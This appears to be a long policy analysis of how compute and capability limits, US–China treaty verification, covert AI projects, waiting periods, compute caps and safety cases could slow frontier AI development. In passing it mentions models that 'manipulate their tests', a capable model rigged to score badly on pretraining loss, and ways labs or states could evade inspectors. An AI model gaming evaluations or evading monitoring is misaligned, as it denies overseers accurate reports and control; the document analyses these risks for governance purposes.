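Alexander reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap for the industry, so the project seems to be short of people and time rather than money. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people that the Future of Life Institute convened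 to plan the work.

### How a fixed limit erodes

Even with perfect inspection, a fixed compute limit would constrain AI capabilities less and less as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. In the more recent *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

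If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^24 × g^t FLOP at the start. At sixfold a year, that equivalent reaches 10^26 FLOP when 6^t = 100, after about 2.6 years (t = ln 100 / ln 6). At threefold a year, it takes about 4.2 years.

| Years after the limit is set | What 10^24 FLOP is then worth, at 3× a year | What 10^24 FLOP is then worth, at 6× a year |
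|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The largest training run in the database of the research group Epoch AI is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer could match that model within the 10^24 FLOP limit in under four years. A developer could probably match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit already. Almost two years after R1's release, doing so would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate of improvement and about 1.3 × 10^23 at the faster one.

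The council could keep lowering the limit to compensate. After 2.6 years at the faster rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s can reach that in 29 days, and the agreement lets anyone own sixteen. Inspectors would then be looking for dangerous training on equipment that people could legally keep in an office. Tightening the rule on private chips would bring many more owners under surveillance.

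These dates assume that improvements found in very large training runs also help small ones, and many do not. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters of it at 10^25. Developers confined to 10^24 might therefore gain less than sixfold a year. But they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

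Later disclosures from Anthropic showed that compute figures can be misleading. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that better algorithms had produced much of the recent improvement, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

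A rule that begins at 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and has recommended 10^25 since June. The halt agreement would still cover a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, which is nearly a hundred times its limit. But the disclosure reduces the margin for error, because a secret project would need fewer chips than the treaty's designers assumed.

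Readers of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this matters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. It argued that Plan A can let researchers publish their algorithms only because inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them, and that there may be far more such clusters than Plan A assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that the model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that an equally capable one would still take about 10^26 with the latest methods. If only the very best models are dangerous enough to need control, training one still requires a large and visible run, at least for now.

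### Limits on capability

Plan A's ceiling applies to capability, which avoids the problem of a fixed amount of compute buying more each year, but requires a way of measuring capability. One candidate is pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

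L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, e^L, would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better.

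OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models in support. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A limit on loss would account for such an acceleration whatever its cause, while a limit on compute would miss gains from better algorithms. For this reason, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment reprinted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

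Developers can also measure loss repeatedly during training, so inspectors could stop a run when it reached the limit. If inspectors instead tested finished models, they would learn about a dangerous ability only after it existed.

The largest gap is that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. Developers who could not lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

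Developers could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they would need to study the training data and code to find subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme, with an independent body to judge compliance.

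Broader tests of ability would detect improvements from every stage of training, but they are becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A treaty ceiling would depend on these measurements, and each country would suspect the other of hiding its models' best performance.

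A treaty can still use compute as a measure, because inspectors can estimate it from chips and electricity before a run begins, without access to a company's secrets. The more promising arrangement is for inspectors to use a low compute threshold to decide which runs to examine, and capability tests to decide whether a run may continue. McCandlish similarly recommends that national regulation consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of each run.

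### Restricting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues would ban some research to slow the efficiency gains that weaken a limit on training compute. Epoch AI's database shows that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year. Freezing the size of training runs without restricting research would reduce that growth to sixfold a year, a substantial slowdown but far from a halt.

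Scher and colleagues would ban work that makes general AI more capable and work that would undermine verification, such as ways of training large models on hardware that inspectors cannot track. The ban could expand to approaches other than today's neural networks, some of which might need far less compute. Work on particular applications, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

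Scher and colleagues call such restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Governments would decide which questions computer scientists may study and would monitor the people qualified to study them, and a repressive state could use the same powers against its critics. The ban might also delay cheaper models that doctors or small companies could run themselves, and a method that makes training more efficient often helps both narrow and general AI. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the rules narrow but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within AI. They think an unrestricted race would put even more power in the hands of a few people.

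Plan A takes a milder approach. Developers would get most of their improvements from larger training runs, which inspectors can count. They would limit their work on new algorithms and publish the research they did. Publication helps outsiders judge whether safety claims are sound, but it also makes improvements available to anyone with unmonitored chips. Secrecy also has risks. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a treaty limits models while companies continue private research, unused discoveries will pile up. A thief could then take them, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended, and AI capabilities might rise to nearly where they would have been without it.

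The use of AI to do research may be the greatest difficulty for such a ban. Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what human researchers are doing, but not what AI agents are doing, and the agents run on the same chips as ordinary customer services. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once an AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than their agreement contains. Inspectors would then have to examine what the models in a data centre were working on, which is the information that companies and their customers most want to keep private.

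## How states could refuse, cheat on or leave an AI treaty

Inspection can show whether a government is keeping its promises, but the government has to make them first. The United States and China have so far promised each other very little about AI, and a simple model from game theory helps explain why.

### The race as a game

Suppose each country can either restrain its AI development or race. The table gives illustrative scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

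| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the laboratories. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does (4 against 3 if it pauses, 1 against 0 if it races), so both race and score 1, when both would score 3 if they paused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned this way in September 2026, according to Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

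Inspections can make complying the better choice. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability q, after which the other country races too and both score 1. A country that cheats can then expect 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, while one that complies gets 3, so complying is better if q is above one third. If a country caught cheating also loses c points as a penalty, the required chance of detection falls to 1/(3 + c). With a penalty of 2, for example, it only has to be above one in five.

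The result depends heavily on how much each government thinks winning is worth. With no penalty for cheating, inspectors must catch 78% of cheats if racing alone scores 10 instead of 4, and 98% if it scores 100, which is closer to Bessent's view.

Suppose racing alone scores only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. Each country would then prefer restraint, as long as it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. Wagman does not expect perfect verification, but thinks it would be enough to make cheating so easy to detect and so harmful to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

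### What the two summits agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

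Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke also thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

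The most specific outcome concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise also covers only the use of AI, so a country could keep it while training new models as fast as it liked.

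The two countries kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent's argument works against a pause by the United States alone, but it does not rule out a pause that each country keeps only while inspectors confirm that the other is complying. China's willingness to accept such a pause was not tested at either summit.

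### Why either country might refuse

China may not think it needs a deal. Plan A assumes that Chinese leaders will want an enforced tie because they are losing the race. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at only about eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident rising power might not see an eight-month gap as a threat to its survival, or accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to close it. The AI Futures Project concedes that this would weaken its argument, but replies that the country falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States might want one more than China does.

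Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the United States and China could both fear catastrophe and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because better evidence of compliance would not persuade either side to accept terms it finds unacceptable.

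Anthropic's position shows the difficulty, because the company supports pacing but also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste the computing advantage that export controls protect. China's leaders could accept every warning about superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposes their military research. The American president would have trouble too, since the AI companies are privately owned, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Plan A has only a 3–15% chance of happening by its authors' individual estimates, according to Friedman.

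Other countries could also refuse. Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement that begins with the United States and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all have bargaining power, and Friedman expects them to demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits.

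### How large a covert project could be

If the main countries sign, Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of the world's AI chips and miss the other 1.5%. In one branch of its scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 0.25% of the roughly 200 million the world would have by the start of 2029.

The 1.5% includes all the chips the count would miss, regardless of owner or use, which comes to 3 million out of 200 million H100-equivalents. The 0.25% includes only those that one government has gathered in a single secret project, about a sixth of the missing chips.

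The project could be larger. The designers estimate that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents on the same total) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate, before allowing for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

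A project with half a million H100-equivalents could train a strong model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the project would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 FLOP in under six days. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* uses a faster rate, at which reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about two days. Even at the slower rate, the project could match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, in under two months. It could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models in less than a week.

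So the safeguard is the covert project's small share of the computing power available for research. Advancing AI requires computing power for many experiments as well as for training the final model, and AI systems that do research need chips of their own. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

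### Would it need more than a decade?

In the covert branch, the project reaches superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the deal takes full effect in 2030. That seems slow, since in the same scenario an unrestricted race would reach superintelligence only about a year after 2030.

Whether this is plausible depends on how much research slows when there is less computing power. If speed were proportional to computing power, a project with 1/200th as much would need 200 years. Research probably does not slow that much, because people can choose their most promising experiments and drop the rest. One simple assumption is that speed varies with computing power raised to some exponent a, so that a project with 1/200th of the power takes 200^a times as long:

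| Exponent a | Time to do one year's work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years |
| 0.7 | 41 years |
| 1 | 200 years |

The scenario's answer comes from using an exponent of 0.5. Nobody has measured the exponent for research on systems this advanced, and at 0.3 the safeguard lasts only five years. The answer also depends on the project's size. At an exponent of 0.5, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about eight years, and one with 2.8 million would need about six.

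Discoveries made elsewhere would shorten all these times. If published research supplied half of the progress the project needed, 14 years would become seven. Plan A would limit this effect by relying on larger training runs instead of new algorithms, since a rival cannot copy a data centre. The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a far more efficient way to learn. One common rough estimate is that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which would mean that 500,000 H100s already do as much as about 200,000 brains. An algorithm as efficient as the brain could therefore make the project's small share of the world's chips much less reassuring.

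Working slowly would also give intelligence services more time to find the project. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 59% chance of staying hidden for five years but only a 23% chance for 14 years. The project would be hard to hide completely because half a million H100s and their cooling would draw roughly 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power-station unit. Newer chips, however, need less electricity for the same work.

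A wait of more than a decade is a reasonable central guess, but five to eight years is also plausible. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain. It also thinks covert projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had taken over most AI research, because they would have less work left to do.

### What chip smuggling shows

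American export controls offer some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the median rate, a project that obtained every smuggled chip would need about three and a half years to collect 500,000.

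The width of that range also shows how little outsiders knew about the trade. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* reports that documented smuggling profits far exceed the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. It recommends more money for enforcement, compulsory location checks for chips and secure ways to report violations.

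These figures make a covert project of the size in Plan A look realistic, but they are weaker evidence that it could stay hidden. Smugglers have to get chips past American officials, but once the chips are in China, a company can use them in an ordinary data centre, because Chinese authorities have no duty to enforce American law. Under a treaty, China would have to declare those chips and let inspectors see them, so the smuggling record probably overstates how many would stay hidden. Smuggling also means that inspectors could not rely on American sales records to work out how many chips to look for.

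Counting chips inside China would not be enough either, because Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Commerce Department's November restrictions cover overseas data centres for this reason.

Hiding chips would also take up a significant part of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. China would then have 2% to 5% of the two countries' total. If its share of all existing chips were similar, a hidden project with 0.25% of the world's computing power would use roughly 5% to 13% of China's. Chinese companies would have to give up those chips, or at least not use them openly.

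### What each side keeps when a deal ends

A government that wants to leave can do so openly. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with expertise it had gained as a member, and a country leaving an AI treaty would likewise keep its engineers, its trained models and everything it had learned from published research. Under Plan A, the United States would also have given up most of its lead. By the time the deal ended, dozens of developers around the world could be able to build superintelligence, whereas only a few companies were close to it at the start.

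Plan A therefore tries to make the growth in computing power reversible. If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the computing power they had added since it began, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Each might hold switches that disable the other's chips, or they might put new data centres in third countries where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone. American data centres might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. A country that broke the deal to get ahead would then lose much of the hardware it needed.

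This would not remove what people had learned, and it might not work quickly enough. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", huge numbers of chips that companies could switch to frontier research as soon as the rules stopped applying. Allowing fewer chips would reduce that danger but make hidden chips matter more. A hidden 100,000 chips would be trivial in a world with hundreds of millions, but could give a country an important advantage if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

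The designers do not expect the deal to last. Friedman reports that they estimate a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk stayed constant at about 6% a year, the deal would have a 27% chance of surviving intact for twenty years and a 14% chance for thirty. The designers therefore want researchers to work on alignment during that time and finish within a decade or two.

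The same calculation gives a worse result for Scher and colleagues' halt, which might have to last for decades. Its supporters can reply that the annual risk might fall as governments got used to the agreement, and that a halt would leave fewer new discoveries for anyone to exploit when it ended. But a deal set to end in 2040 would give each side more reason to cheat as that date approached, because cheating would put less future cooperation at risk.

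### Sanctions and trade

Sanctions are the obvious penalty for a country that refuses to join or breaks the rules, and they need not depend on trust. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks then become more cautious about doing business with them, which gives those countries' governments a reason to improve their controls. A similar list could put pressure on a small country that hosted unmonitored data centres, but it would probably have less effect on the United States or China, whose markets other countries cannot easily avoid.

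Denying a country advanced chips is a more direct penalty, and the United States already does this to China for other reasons. This penalty may be getting weaker. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November, but Bessent said China had ordered few because it was building its own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If so, the threat of denying chips remains useful for now, though it gives China another reason to become self-sufficient.

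In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the United States give up throttling, or holding back China's AI progress, in exchange for pacing, a mutual slowdown. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. In the game above, throttling lowers China's score for racing by making China less likely to win. If racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3, throttling must lower the racing score by more than 1 to make restraint the better choice. If China thinks winning is worth 10, throttling must lower the score by more than 7.

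Broader trade sanctions might sway a government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth, but not one that thinks its survival depends on winning. The threat would also be hard to believe, because such sanctions would hurt American companies and consumers, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. That same ability to retaliate would help a treaty by giving Beijing a way to punish Washington for cheating. But each government also uses trade threats for other purposes. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the two were still negotiating over a tariff truce and lower duties on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and neither could use the same threat both to win trade concessions and to enforce an AI treaty.

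### Threats of sabotage

States might also enforce limits by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in 2025. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could disable the rival's project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. The threat would deter both states from making such a bid. This would not require a treaty, which is an advantage when governments refuse to sign one.

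Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the arrangement would stay stable. Each state must be able to see how far its rival has got and interfere in time. Security at AI projects must therefore be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. A rival's progress is easier to monitor and disrupt while training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, and that could change. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. Sabotage can also destroy the information that inspectors need, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did.

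Plan A's agreed destruction of data centres would use the same kind of deterrence, but each country would know in advance what the other could do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal, such as a missile launch that radar can detect and that each side knows the other can detect. Warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree. A government might also disable its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on AI chips. The AI Futures Project replies that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose.

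Friedman contrasts the data centres with nuclear forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines. A country with submarines can wait during a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate, whereas one that expects to lose its data centres has a reason to strike first, even after a false alarm. Plan A would reduce this danger if its switches could disable chips without permanently damaging them, since a government could then reverse a mistake.

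### Who judges the evidence

All these penalties require someone to decide that a country has cheated. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, five of which are doing forbidden work. Their instruments detect 95% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of honest sites. The inspectors would get about five correct alarms and 20 false ones, so only about one in five would be genuine. If the flagged sites then took a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 92% of those that failed both would be violators. But a cheating government could refuse the second test, and an honest one might also refuse it to protect military secrets.

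Officials would then have to decide whether the refusal was suspicious enough to justify sanctions or sabotage, and they might have reasons to ignore it. The AI Futures Project lists ways its plan could fail, including regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and officials who underestimate risks because they want a project to succeed. A president who had just negotiated a trade agreement might prefer to treat an anomaly as an accounting error. Friedman criticizes the term "trustless" verification for a related reason, which is that both countries would still have to trust the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whoever settled disputes.

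Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would require them to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development before a model gains a dangerous ability. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unexplained jump in computing power. Officials would still have to judge whether a sign had appeared, but they would have less freedom to change the standard after seeing who had broken it.

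Friedman would begin with narrower obligations, such as inspections of declared civilian data centres and joint tests for particular catastrophic abilities, and would include withdrawal periods and third-party dispute resolution. Each government could then see how the other handled a disputed finding while the penalties were still small and reversible. The disadvantage is that building trust this way could take years, and AI capabilities would keep growing in the meantime.

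## Speed limits on AI companies without a treaty

A government can slow its own AI companies before it has any agreement with a rival, and most of the practical proposals of late 2026 begin with that step. They would gain months, or perhaps a year, for researchers to make models safer and diplomats to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, partly because rivals that agree to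 slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this in November with five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

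1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
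4. A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The essay still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The fifth principle leaves the most questions unanswered. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that pacing is more promising than a pause because it lets governments adjust the speed of AI development instead of stopping it and later resuming from a worse position. But the paper adds that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

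### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety rules. This work does not slow development by itself, but the other limits depend on evaluators or someone like them doing it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, while evaluators paid a similar amount would probably depend on the company's own funders. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

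Amodei's third principle addresses part of this problem by making access compulsory, but it does not settle how the evaluators would be paid. A public agency could employ them itself or fund them through a levy on the industry. It would still have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

### Waiting periods

Amodei suggests a waiting period as a speed limit. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Researchers would keep using older models in the meantime.

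The wait matters most when AI is improving itself quickly. Suppose only the newest model can do the research for the next one. If each generation takes a year, a 75-day wait adds about a fifth to that time. If AI has cut the time to 30 days, the same wait raises it to 105 days, three and a half times as long. The real effect would be smaller, since older models could do some of the work.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect. The table gives the median delay to two milestones: AI that can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

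| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These medians come from wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

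Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment for models that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei calls that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic may lose customers because of the six-week delay, but its researchers keep working, and the later training run can use whatever they discover.

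A company could also evade a waiting period by running the forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) concludes that auditors need a full account of a company's computing even to enforce a rule that does not mention computing.

### Caps on research computing

A cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen describe a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this capability research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. In their example of a slower pace, capability research falls to about 20%, while serving customers rises to 51% and other research to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement,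 by about a year.

A simple formula gives a sense of why the effect is large. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Cutting research computing from 64% to 15% of the total, with labour unchanged, would slow progress to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its previous rate. The slowdown should be larger in practice, because AI agents now do some of the labour and the chips they run on would count toward the cap. Tadepalli also argues that growth in research computing explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's estimate implied, which makes a cap look more effective.

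Companies would publish totals from their computing logs, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that a company says do not advance capabilities. The easiest way to cheat would be to label capability research as safety research. The two overlap so much that staff could do this without consciously lying. A company could also move experiments to outside computers. Because the cap is a percentage of total computing, a company that doubled its computing could double its research without breaking the rule.

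elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would prefer to combine them. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period becomes more useful as AI takes over the research.

Regulators could instead require more safety research without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that diverts computing power from customers to safety research. In the baseline case, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how effectively additional computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured well.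 Gan also limits how long the regulator can delay any capability, so the comparison does not cover long slowdowns.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The company submits it to outside auditors, and if the auditors are not convinced, development stops until the company addresses their concerns. Amodei appears to prefer this general approach, which would block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security, to a computing cap. A company with good evidence could proceed, and patients and businesses would not have to wait for models that pose little danger.

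Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that the method would stop companies too late. Westover compares it to planning to brake only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Rivals might also steal a company's algorithms before it had built any model that auditors would block. A last-minute stop would leave little time for diplomacy, and a promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies than making a sacrifice now by slowing down.

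Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies with billions of dollars at stake pressed them to approve models, and approval could become a formality. The process could also favour some companies over others, or discourage companies from running tests that might produce unfavourable results. But Westover acknowledges that auditors might instead hold up safe models for too long.

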